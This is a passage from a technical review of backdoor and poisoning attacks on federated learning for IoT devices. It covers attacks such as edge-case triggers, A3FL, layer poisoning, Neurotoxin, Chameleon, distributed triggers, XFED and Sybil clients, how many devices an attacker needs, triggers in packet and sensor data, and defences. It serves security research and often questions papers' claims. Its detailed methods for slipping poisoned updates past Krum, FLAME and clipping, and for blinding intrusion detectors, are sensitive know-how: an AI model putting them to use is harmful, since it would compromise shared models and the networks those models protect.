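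The attacker has to guess the server's limit on the length of an update. One way is to send longer and longer updates from a compromised client until the server bans it. Another is to train several models without the backdoor and measure how far training moves them, assuming that the server sets the limit high enough to accept most honest clients.

An attack that stays within the limit takes longer. In the one-parameter example, an update no longer than the longest honest one moves the parameter by at most 0.004 in a round of ten clients, so the attacker must be selected about ten times to match the effect of one scaled update. In a fleet of 1,000 clients with 10 per round, a single device would need about 1,000 rounds to be selected that often, and honest updates would erode the backdoor in between. Several malicious clients can speed this up by dividing the work, or even the trigger, among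 themselves. On the word task, five malicious clients in a round of 100 produced 50% backdoor accuracy with updates of normal length.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered a server that tests each client's model and rejects inaccurate ones. They ran 100 rounds on the photographs with a shared model that was already 91% accurate. Of the 100 clients, 28 returned at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, because their data were so lopsided. A server that rejected such models would have excluded useful clients even with no attacker. This directly supports the conclusion that a rule based only on updates must admit some harm or exclude some honest devices.

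### Rare inputs with no added trigger

Honest clients weaken a backdoor when their own data contradict it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore chose trigger inputs that honest clients would almost never have. They call a set of inputs "p-edge-case" if each input has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. The inputs are genuine and unaltered. Examples included photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records labelled "1".

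The malicious client trains on a mix of rare and ordinary examples. The attack worked well when rare examples made up somewhat more than half of the mix. It was weak when there were too few of them or when the client trained only on them.

In the test on photographs, 10 of 200 clients took part in each round, and one malicious client took part in every tenth round, about as often as would happen by chance if an attacker controlled two clients, or 1%. Clients that only poisoned their data got the backdoor past norm clipping, which shortens overlong updates, but not past Krum, which keeps only the one update closest to its neighbours. Clients that also trained within a distance limit got past every defence in the test. Krum helped them, because it discarded the honest updates whenever it picked the malicious one. Across all tasks, Wang and colleagues found that 0.5% to 1% of clients were enough.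 The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the rare examples with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of those examples.

The same paper has some of the clearest evidence that Krum and Multi-Krum also reject updates from honest devices. Wang and colleagues gave Southwest photographs to ten honest clients as well as to the attacker. Krum then never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, occasionally accepted one, but only in rounds that included more than one of those ten honest clients. In another test, Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected an honest client with 588 correctly labelled pictures of another airline's planes, and the shared model classified those planes badly.

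Wang and colleagues also proved a connection between backdoors and adversarial examples. Suppose someone can fool a network on k inputs by changing each of them by at most ε. Under certain conditions, a change to one layer's weights of size at most

ε × √k / ρ

fools the network on the unaltered inputs and leaves its output on the ordinary examples as it was. Here ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. So a network that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs may also be easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is rarely true of a full training set. The theorem explains how a backdoor can hide in a small change, but it does not establish that every federated model has room for one.

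### Triggers optimised during training

Instead of choosing a trigger in advance, an attacker can adjust it to the model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, noticed that earlier optimised triggers worked almost perfectly on the malicious client's own model but poorly on the shared model after averaging. They tried to prepare the trigger for this change. Their attacker looks for the trigger δ that minimises

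L(x + δ; w) + λ × L(x + δ; w′),

averaged over the client's examples x. L measures how far a model is from giving the attacker's label, w is the current shared model and w′ is a copy that the attacker trains to ignore the trigger. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger against both models and training w′ to resist it. The client then puts the finished trigger on a quarter of its data and trains as usual.

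Zhang and colleagues attacked for only 100 rounds, near the end of training on the small colour photographs. With one malicious client in 100 and 10 clients per round, about 10 of the 1,000 updates in those rounds would have been malicious. Under norm clipping, their attack had a success rate of 99.75%, while four rival attacks reached at most 13.9%. Because the trigger was added to every test picture, 13.9% may be barely better than having no backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.28 percentage points under any of the twelve server rules for which they report it.

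This strongly supports the premise that an attacker can control enough clients, because one device in 100 was enough even with a defence in place. The second term in the formula may not explain the attack's success, since removing it by setting λ to zero changed the success rate under norm clipping by only about half a percentage point. Optimising the trigger, with or without that term, seems to have mattered more. An optimised trigger may also fool a model that has no backdoor, as an adversarial example would, so part of the success may not come from poisoning.

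### Changes confined to a few layers

A neural network processes its input in layers, and a backdoor may depend on only one or two of them. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, showed this by exchanging layers between an honest and a backdoored copy of a five-layer network. Moving a single layer into the honest copy was enough to transfer the backdoor. Their attacker finds such layers in three steps:

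1. Train an honest model, then train it further on triggered examples to get a malicious one.
2. Replace each layer of the malicious model in turn with its honest counterpart, and rank the layers by how much the attack success rate drops.
3. Copy layers from the malicious model into the honest one in that order, until the success rate reaches a set fraction of the malicious model's.

The malicious client then sends a model that contains the backdoor only in the selected layers. For the other layers, it uses the average of the benign models that the attacker's clients have trained, which puts the update near the centre of the benign updates. The attacker can also simulate the server's defence and restore layers to their benign values until the update passes the simulated defence.

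Zhuang and colleagues tested this attack against FLAME, a defence that groups updates by similarity and discards outliers. In their test, 10% of clients were malicious and the training data were non-IID photographs. FLAME accepted 93% of the malicious updates but only 59% of the honest ones. Against an ordinary backdoor attack, it had accepted about 6% of the malicious updates and 75% of the honest ones. A harmful update can therefore look more typical than many honest updates, which matters most for defences that discard outliers.

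A layer taken from one model does not fit well into another because it has adapted to different inputs from the layers before it. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, February 2026) adds a step to address this. Its layer smoothing attack freezes the honest layers and briefly retrains the inserted ones on triggered data so that the two sets work together.

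The attack success rate against FLAME was 96.98% on an 18-layer network and the same photographs, compared with 82.14% for the method of Zhuang and colleagues and 7.22% for ordinary backdoor training. Clean accuracy was 72%, about the same as without an attack. These figures come from the best run, so typical results may be lower. The success rate under FLAME was only 66.28% on pictures of clothing with a small five-layer network, less than a percentage point above Zhuang and colleagues' method. Many IoT devices could run only a small network, so this weaker result may be more relevant.

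The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Foroughi and colleagues report that FLAME accepted 89.5% of the malicious updates from their attack on the 18-layer network and 57% of those from the older layer attack. Zhuang and colleagues, who developed the older attack, had reported 93% for it. The two papers give acceptance rates for two other attacks that match to the second decimal place, so a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

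### Meaningful objects as triggers

Most experiments use a small patch in the corner of a picture as the trigger, but a real camera would never record such a patch. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) instead used sunglasses on people and a small blue cap above a stop sign, both added to existing photographs by an image-editing model. The attacker wanted a hair-colour classifier to label anyone in sunglasses as black-haired, and a traffic-sign classifier to assign stop signs with a cap to a different class.

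The malicious client minimises a loss with three terms. The first measures classification error, with triggered pictures given the attacker's label. The second pushes apart the model's internal representations of the clean and triggered versions of a picture when they are too similar, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger object. The third penalises distance between the client's model and the shared model.

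In the March 2026 study, two of eight clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On the hair task with an 18-layer network, Multi-Krum limited plain backdoor training to a success rate of 52.1%, but the new attack reached 84.5%. Clean accuracy was 79.5%, down from 87.5% with only the honest clients, a loss that an operator might notice. Under FLAME, the two attacks had nearly equal success rates, at 59.3% and 59.8% on the hair task and 98.8% and 99.4% on traffic signs. The high rates on traffic signs show that the object itself was already an effective trigger without the extra terms.

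The gain under Multi-Krum supports the premise that harmful updates can look like honest ones. The study helps little in estimating how many clients an attacker needs, because a quarter of an IoT fleet would be a great many devices. It did not test real objects in front of a camera either. Sunglasses are also common, and if honest clients had enough correctly labelled pictures of people wearing them, those pictures would weaken the backdoor, as Wang and colleagues found with their rare inputs.

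### How long a backdoor lasts

Persistence is how long a backdoor survives after the attacker stops, which may happen because a compromised device drops out of training or receives a software update. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) measures persistence by the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack during which its success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%.

Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the parameters that the backdoors depend on. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The malicious client finds the small percentage of parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round, and does not change them when it trains the backdoor. This works because a few parameters account for most of the change in a typical round. Neurotoxin adds one line of code to an existing attack.

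Dai and Li (2023) studied how honest clients' data affects whether a backdoor lasts. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Ordinary car pictures resemble the poisoned ones but have a different label, so training on them erases the backdoor. Bird pictures share the attacker's label and help preserve the backdoor. Dai and Li confirmed both effects by removing each kind of picture from the honest clients' data. Their attack, *Chameleon*, therefore first trains the model to represent poisoned pictures much like birds and unlike cars. It then freezes the part of the model that produces these representations and trains only the final classifier.

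The table gives lifespans at the 50% threshold. All the experiments used norm clipping, and the tasks differ too much to compare the two methods.

| Method | Trigger | Lifespan in rounds | Best alternative in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Opening of a sentence | 67 | 11 |
| Neurotoxin | One common word | 122 | 32 |
| Chameleon | Car in front of a striped wall | 1,106 | 283 |
| Chameleon | Car with racing stripes | 264 | 70 |
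| Chameleon | Bicycle on a black background | 661 | 229 |

Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin depends heavily on the conditions. When Dai and Li made the clients' data more skewed, by lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.9 to 0.5, Chameleon's lifespan on the bicycle task fell from 661 rounds to 261, while Neurotoxin's rose from 112 to 230, nearly closing the gap. Adding FLAME to norm clipping cut Chameleon's lifespan on this task to 102 rounds. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one reduced the time that Neurotoxin's striped-wall backdoor stayed above 40% from 221 rounds to 7, and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567.

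A3FL's optimised trigger may produce the longest-lasting backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five malicious clients in 100, and its success rate was still above 80% when they ended the experiment, 1,000 rounds after the last poisoned update.

A backdoor that persists after the attack ends makes it more plausible that an attacker can control enough clients, since temporary control may be sufficient. But the Neurotoxin and Chameleon experiments guaranteed the attacker one client in every round of the attack, which lasted from 40 to 230 rounds in most tests. If the server picks ten clients at random each round, an attacker must control about a tenth of all clients to have one selected per round on average. In Neurotoxin's weakest attack, only 0.2% of all updates were poisoned, but an attacker would need to control a much larger share of the devices to send those updates in consecutive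 rounds.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on the training schedule as well as the number of rounds it survives. A backdoor that survives 1,000 rounds lasts about six weeks if the fleet trains hourly, while one that survives only 67 rounds lasts more than two months if the fleet trains daily. Some operators will stop training and install the finished model on devices that rarely receive updates. The attacker then only needs the backdoor to be present in the final round for it to stay on those devices until someone replaces the model.

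## How many devices an attacker controls and how they coordinate

Some backdoors need only one compromised device, but experiments often guarantee that the server selects it. What an attacker can do depends on the share of all clients it controls, how many of them the server selects in a round, and how many malicious updates the server accepts over all of training. Many papers report only the first of these.

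### From a share of the fleet to accepted updates

Suppose an attacker controls a share p of a large fleet and the server picks m clients at random. Each pick misses the attacker with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the round includes at least one malicious client is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Many simulations select ten clients per round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that a server in production may select as many as 5,000.

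| Clients per round | Share 0.01% | Share 0.1% | Share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

Random selection makes the attacker's influence vary from round to round, but the average stays the same because malicious clients still send a fraction p of all updates in the long run. If each round uses 100 clients and 0.1% of the fleet is malicious, about nine rounds in ten contain no attacker. In the others, a single malicious client usually supplies 1% of the updates, ten times the attacker's share of the fleet. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker sends about 100 of the 100,000 updates, and honest clients can erode a backdoor in the rounds between them.

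The server may then reject some of those updates. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave an attacker 4 of 100 clients. The server picked 10 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, so the attacker sent about 80 updates. The table applies the paper's acceptance rates for a backdoor in small colour photographs to those 80 updates.

| Server's defence | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success rate |
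|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | about 4 | 9% |
| FLAME | about 17 | 28% |
| FLTrust | about 51 | 21% |
| Norm clipping with added noise | all 80 | 71% |

The attacker share was 4% in every row, but the number of malicious updates accepted varied twentyfold. FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from trusted data, accepted three times as many as FLAME but left a weaker backdoor, probably because it gives doubtful updates less weight. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the total weight of the malicious updates as well as their number.

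### The case for tiny shares

Experiments on untargeted attacks have usually given the attacker 20% to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider this far too high for large systems. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to have a quarter of its clients. The researchers estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They base these limits on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of infected devices.

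The main argument against an attacker controlling a large share of devices is cost. An attacker could buy devices at about $25 each and break into them, rent access to an existing botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build a new one through a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training software changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control more than 10% of the devices, but would probably control the server too.

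They also tested these shares in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 to 50 of which took part in each round. Under plain averaging, model poisoning at 0.01% cut accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on small colour photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports a loss of 10 points, but its results section reports about 2. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter), losses stayed below one point.

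The result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks because Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Without a limit on the length of updates, a malicious client can multiply its update by a huge number, and they acknowledge that learning stops once the server selects such a client. The score therefore largely measures how accurate the model became before that happened. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 clients per round, it first selects a malicious one after 200 rounds on average, by which time the operator may have saved a good model. With 5,000 clients per round, this takes two or three rounds on average.

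The evidence for norm clipping is better, because it caps the length of each update, which rules out this attack. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest attack on norm clipping reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost no accuracy.

None of this covers backdoors. The word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 clients out of 80,000. That is 0.01%, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker, so an operator who accepts their limit could still have reason to worry about backdoors.

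### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough protection. They agree that directing 200,000 devices, 20% of a fleet of a million, from a command server would be impractical, since firewalls could detect the traffic and the server would be a single point of failure. They propose malware that needs no command server. Every infected device carries the same instructions and computes its own malicious update without contacting the others.

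Earlier attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* estimate the spread of honest updates by pooling data from several of the attacker's devices. An XFED client has only its own data and the shared models it has received. In each round it takes four steps:

1. It trains honestly and obtains a model, v.
2. For each parameter, it lists the recent changes in the shared model from one round to the next. It finds their median and the median distance from that median, and adds four times this distance to the median.
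3. It treats the results for all parameters as one long vector and computes its length, μ.
4. It returns v − μ × v/‖v‖.

If a parameter's last five changes were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the median is 0.02 and the median distance from it is 0.01, so the parameter contributes 0.06 to the vector. Mouri and colleagues assume that honest clients' models differ from one another by about as much as the shared model changes in a round, and therefore that a shift of length μ will pass as normal variation.

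The paper calls v an update, but its formulas define v as the client's whole model, so the last step shrinks every parameter by the same proportion. If v has length 50 and μ is 2, the client multiplies every parameter by 0.96. All clients in a round start from the same shared model, so their trained models are nearly alike and independent attackers shift the model in nearly the same direction. This may explain why they don't need to communicate.

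The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients are malicious. Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which is a tougher test of a defence than using accuracy from the best round. The motion data came from the phones of 30 people, with one client per person. In the test on shopping records, the server picked 100 of 10,000 clients per round, while every client took part in the other two tests.

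| Server's rule | Handwritten digits, 100 clients | Phone motion sensors, 30 clients | Shopping records, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 60.1 | 70.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 15.5 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 10.5 | 40.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 56.2 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The attack often did more damage than attacks with more information. There were exceptions. For example, on the shopping records with 10,000 clients, Min-Max did slightly more damage to Multi-Krum, a loss of 42.5 points. On the digits data, controlling 5% of clients was enough to defeat FLAME and four other defences. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data. Where it can't, they recommend Multi-Krum if the attacker controls less than 20% of clients.

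XFED needs the changes between consecutive shared models, and the paper assumes that the server sends every new model to every client. That assumption is doubtful for large fleets, because in standard federated averaging only the selected clients receive the model. A device selected once in 100 rounds would see models 100 rounds apart and would have to estimate the usual change per round from those.

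Mouri and colleagues tested attackers controlling at least 1% of devices, a hundred times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning, so the two sets of experiments do not contradict each other. The papers disagree about whether malware could infect several per cent of a fleet. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems. These cases show that malware can spread quietly, but the paper does not compare the number of infected devices with the size of any fleet. Doing without a command server reduces only the work of coordination. The attacker must still infect as many devices, and malware that receives no instructions may stop working when the operator changes the training software.

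### Botnets, bought devices and fake clients

Attackers take over IoT devices through factory-set passwords, unpatched firmware, malicious apps, tampered updates and physical access. The number of devices they need to control a given share of the fleet depends on its size.

| Fleet | 0.01% | 0.1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clients | 1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 1 million clients | 100 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
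| 1 billion clients | 100,000 | 1 million | 200 million |

Mirai, a botnet made up largely of cameras, routers and video recorders, had about 600,000 devices at its peak in late 2016. That would be 60% of a million clients, or 0.06% of a billion, which is between the two ceilings of Shejwalkar and colleagues. But Mirai's devices came from many makers and belonged to many owners, so only a small share could have been in any one training fleet. The size of a botnet therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the attacker's share of clients depends on how many of its devices train the same model.

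That overlap is likely to be either very small or very large. If 30% of an operator's gateways share a flaw, an attacker who discovers it could go from controlling no gateways to controlling nearly 30% of them. Ceilings of 0.01% and 0.1% seem reasonable for phones, which come from many makers and run malware scanners, but much less so for a fleet of identical devices that rarely receive updates. A share of 20% is too high to assume by default, but an operator of such a fleet should not rule it out.

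An attacker who needs only a small share of the fleet can buy the devices cheaply. At $25 each, 100 devices cost $2,500 and 1,000 cost $25,000, not counting the cost of breaking into them. This works only if anyone who buys the product can add it to the fleet, which is not the case for a utility's electricity meters.

An attacker can also invent clients. Sybil identities are several client identities run by one attacker, often as software on a single computer. To reach a share p among N genuine clients, the attacker needs

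pN / (1 − p)

of them, because each fake client also enlarges the fleet. A share of 20% alongside a million genuine clients takes 250,000 fake ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, a share of about 17%. Its attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the malicious updates pointing the same way from round to round so that they do not cancel out. When Mouri and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, it cost 84 points under plain averaging but less than 4 under FLAME.

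Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems block Sybil identities, and suggest that a provider who cannot block them should fix that before using federated learning. A mobile network can do this because every subscription has its own secret key, stored in a SIM. If the server accepts only one client per subscription, each fake client needs its own SIM and contract, and an order for 250,000 SIMs would probably attract attention. The server has to link each training client to a subscription, because if it only checks an account name, one SIM can carry any number of fake clients. The rule also doesn't stop hijacked devices, which already have valid SIMs.

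### Splitting a trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can give each a different task. The best-known method is the distributed backdoor attack, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *DBA*. They divided an image trigger into four small bars. Each malicious client put one bar on some of its training pictures and labelled those pictures with the class the attacker chose. No client trained on the complete trigger, but the shared model responded to it more strongly than to any single bar. The clients have to agree on the division only once, before training.

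In one test on handwritten digits, four clients each trained on one part of a trigger and sent one scaled-up update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In a comparison run, a single client trained on the complete trigger and sent one scaled-up update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the attack success rate was 89% for the divided trigger and 21% for the complete one. Xie and colleagues concluded that distributed backdoors last longer and are harder to detect.

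The two attacks used nearly the same total number of trigger pixels, but different numbers of attackers and updates. One sent four malicious updates and the other sent one, so the result could have come from the extra updates rather than from dividing the trigger.

Another set of tests included all the attackers in every round to save time. In the image tests, 4 of the 100 clients were attackers, and all 4 were among the 10 clients in each round, so they supplied 40% of the updates. Random selection would put all 4 in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds.

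### What the extra attackers contribute

To distinguish between the two explanations, Lian and colleagues searched the literature up to 5 November 2026 and analysed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients. None compared a divided trigger with a complete one used by the same number of attackers, and twelve did not measure whether the backdoor survived after the attackers stopped. None of 15 later papers that used DBA as a benchmark checked whether a single piece of the trigger still worked.

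They then carried out 875 training runs, 20 of which did not finish. The main comparisons had three versions, with the same clients, data and random selections in each:

- one attacker with the complete trigger
- four attackers, each with the complete trigger
- four attackers, each with one piece

The difference between the first two gives the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between the last two gives the effect of splitting. Other runs used 14 attackers, overlapping pieces, different layouts or a defence at the server. In most runs, the server selected 10 of 100 clients at random for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients.

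Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in all 30 measured combinations of task, network and timing, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one, on a different task from the smallest gain. Splitting the trigger changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points where both versions were tuned equally carefully. The table shows both effects on small colour photographs after the 100 honest rounds.

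| Network | Adding three attackers | Splitting, pieces close together | Splitting, pieces in the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | +36.0 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| 11 layers | +37.1 | −16.5 | +10.0 |

Xie and colleagues had placed the bars close together, a layout in which splitting usually weakened the backdoor or made little difference. With the bars in the four corners of the picture, splitting made the backdoor stronger. The corner layout also helped on traffic signs, but only by 2.6 points.

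Lian and colleagues also reproduced the original one-update-per-attacker test on the photographs. After 100 honest rounds, the divided trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who sent one update, in line with the original claim. But the advantage came from sending four updates. Four attackers with the complete trigger beat the one-update attacker by 22.8 points, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four.

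Splitting the trigger changed what the model learned. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. An attacker may therefore need to show a camera only one piece, and a defender who tests only the complete trigger could miss that a single piece works.

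Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates get past the server. With the pieces close together, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust accepted updates from split and complete triggers at similar rates. In the corner layout, however, the split backdoor was harder to remove after training. After a repair method that reconstructs triggers and trains the model to ignore them, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger.

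The main finding is convincing because the gain from more attackers was large and appeared in every repetition. The finding about layout is more tentative because Lian and colleagues added those runs after seeing the main results, and moving pieces to the corners changes both their separation and their position. On two small networks, splitting lowered the success rate by more than 50 points until the attackers trained for longer, and nobody repeated the corner test on those networks with longer training. Each comparison had only five repetitions.

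All the triggers were patches on images, so the results may not apply to triggers in radio signals or sensor readings. The main comparisons also used plain averaging. Increasing the attackers from one to four also increased their share of the clients from 1% to 4%, so the runs are weak evidence about an attacker who controls 0.01%.

### Updates that shrink but keep their sum

More demanding attacks require malicious clients to coordinate in every round. Alharbi, Guo and Yu designed one for IoT systems in 2024, and Lian and colleagues include it in their review. The malicious clients train on poisoned data, and a coordinator then adjusts their updates so that each becomes shorter while their sum stays the same. Plain averaging depends only on the sum, so the adjustment doesn't change the attack's effect on the shared model, but it makes the updates harder to detect for a server that looks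 for long ones.

A model with two parameters shows how this is possible. Suppose two malicious clients have the updates (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has length 5, and their sum is (6, 0). The coordinator subtracts 3 from the second number of the first update and adds 3 to the second number of the other, which gives (3, 1) and (3, −1). The sum is still (6, 0), but each length is now about 3.2. A server that clips updates to length 4 would shorten the original pair, reducing their sum to (4.8, 0), but would leave the adjusted pair unchanged.

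No matter how the coordinator divides the work among k clients, the longest update must be at least 1/k as long as the sum of their updates. A strong attack with short updates therefore needs many malicious clients in the same round, and their number depends on the attacker's share of clients and on which clients the server selects. The adjustments also cancel only if all the updates arrive and the server weights them equally. If the server drops (3, −1), the other update makes an unwanted change to the second parameter.

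In the main experiments by Alharbi, Guo and Yu, 20% of clients were malicious (8 of 40 or 16 of 80). Every client took part in every round, so the attack's coordinator always had all of its malicious clients available. Separate runs lowered participation to 30%. The attack began after 500 clean rounds and ran for 100 rounds. It was tested on four datasets, one of them images of industrial parts, against norm clipping with noise and two other defences. Alharbi, Guo and Yu did not report how long the backdoor lasted after the attack ended.

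In a deployed network, the coordinator would have to learn which of its clients the server had selected, collect their updates and return the adjusted versions before the round ended. This would be difficult with battery-powered sensors that wake briefly to transmit, and much easier with gateways that have mains power and a permanent connection.

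## Poison and triggers in sensor, traffic and radio data

Most backdoor experiments use images, but IoT devices also produce packets, sensor readings and radio measurements. An attacker can change any pixel of a stored image, but a modified packet must still reach its destination, and false position data must not put a vehicle in two places at once. A backdoor in a model trained on such data is useful only if the attacker can produce its trigger in real traffic, sensor readings or radio signals.

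### Triggers that an attacker can produce

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) distinguishes replacement triggers, which set a feature to a fixed value, from addition triggers, which add a fixed amount to the existing value. Padding every packet with 40 bytes would be an addition trigger. The paper's experiments use a replacement trigger in the packet's time-to-live field, which stops lost packets from circulating forever.

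The time-to-live field in an IP packet is a convenient place for a trigger because the sender chooses its starting value, up to 255, and each router subtracts one. If the trigger value is 100 and there are 12 routers between the attacker and the detector, the attacker sends 112. An infected camera in the same home as the detector can send 100. Most systems start at 64, 128 or 255, so few ordinary packets arrive with a value of 100, and training data from honest clients would seldom contradict the backdoor. The trigger fails if the route changes length or a gateway resets the field before the detector reads it.

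Other features leave the attacker less freedom.

| Input | What an attacker can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet size | Add padding | The network's maximum packet size |
| Packet timing | Delay packets | Some attacks only work at high speed |
| Position in a vehicle's message | Claim any coordinates | Receivers can compare them with radio range and earlier positions |
| Temperature or light reading | Heat or illuminate the sensor | The sensor's range and how fast it responds |
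| Radio measurement | Add signals or noise | Transmit power and distance; cancelling an existing signal is hard |

Many traffic datasets contain only summary statistics for each connection, and these depend on one another. If a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, its average packet size is 500 bytes. Changing only the average to 700 creates a record that no real traffic could produce, so experiments that edit these statistics directly can overstate what an attacker could do.

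*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) used a position of (0, 0) as a trigger to make a model classify malicious messages between vehicles as benign. Vehicles report their own positions, so an attacker can simply claim to be at (0, 0). However, a receiver could discard the message if the claimed position is too far away for the radio signal to have come from there.

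### How a detector learns to ignore an attack

One common type of intrusion detector learns what traffic is normal for each kind of device and raises an alarm when traffic departs from that pattern. An attacker who gets malicious traffic into the training data can train the detector to treat that traffic as normal.

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can poison a federated intrusion detection system without controlling any of its clients. The clients are home gateways, each of which records the traffic of the devices in its home and trains a model for each device type. The attacker controls only some of the devices. An infected weather station, for example, mixes malware traffic with its ordinary messages, and the gateway trains on both as usual. After the server averages the models, the malware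 can operate unnoticed even in homes where the attacker had no device during training.

The attacker must add the malware traffic gradually, because gateways do not train on traffic that the current detector flags. In tests on five device types, the attacker could add an average of about 37 malicious samples per 100 ordinary ones before the detector raised an alarm. This is more than a quarter of the combined traffic, although Nguyen and colleagues call the injected amounts small.

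In a test with 100 gateways, the shared model accepted all the malicious traffic when 20% of gateways had an infected device and each of those devices added 35 malicious samples per 100. The attack was less successful when 5% of gateways or fewer were affected. The test used simulated gateways and real traffic, recorded from 46 household devices and from devices infected with the Mirai malware. Checking that a gateway runs unmodified software would not expose this attack, because the software is intact and the traffic it recorded really occurred.

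This backdoor has no added trigger, so it only hides traffic that resembles what the attacker injected. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which the attacker adds a trigger to one device's benign traffic and the detector learns to associate the trigger with normal behaviour. In the experiments, the detector tended to accept attack traffic with the trigger, even from other devices, but still recognised attacks without it. The attacker did not need to put attack traffic into the training data, where the current detector might have flagged it.

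### Flipped labels and altered features

Other detectors learn from examples labelled benign or malicious. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) compared label flipping and feature poisoning as attacks on such detectors. Feature poisoning leaves the labels unchanged and alters the values of the feature that matters most to the classification. The experiment used two public traffic datasets and only two clients, one of them malicious.

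On the first dataset, flipping 1% of the malicious client's labels reduced accuracy from 0.968 to 0.043, which an operator would easily notice. Feature poisoning at 1% left accuracy at 0.964, with an attack success rate of 0.963. Nowroozi and colleagues concluded that feature poisoning is the more dangerous attack because it is hard to detect.

The results don't support this conclusion well. Flipping 3% of the labels left accuracy at 0.968, while flipping 10% reduced it to 0.032. These figures add up to one, as they would if the model gave every record the same label in one run and the opposite label in the other. Without an attack, the clients' training loss was 0.64, little better than the 0.69 of a model that assigns both labels equal probability. The model may have learned very little even without an attack.

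The success rate for feature poisoning is also doubtful. It rose and fell with accuracy, and both were near 0.05 when 3% of the values were poisoned. Nowroozi and colleagues calculated the rate on test records in which they had altered the important feature. If the rate is the share of those records that the model still classified correctly, a value of 0.96 means the alteration had almost no effect. The attack edited one column in a table of traffic statistics, and the paper does not show that anyone could send traffic with those values.

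### Two defences for intrusion detection

Alkazaz (2026), in *FedSecure*, proposes a defence that needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the number of attackers:

1. The server groups updates that lie close together and discards those outside the main group.
2. It finds the geometric median of the remaining updates, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
3. It measures how closely each remaining update agrees in direction with the median, as a cosine similarity s, and weights the update in proportion to e^(2s).

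An update with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 3.3 times as much as one with 0.3. This weighting should stabilise training, but it also reduces the influence of honest devices with rare data.

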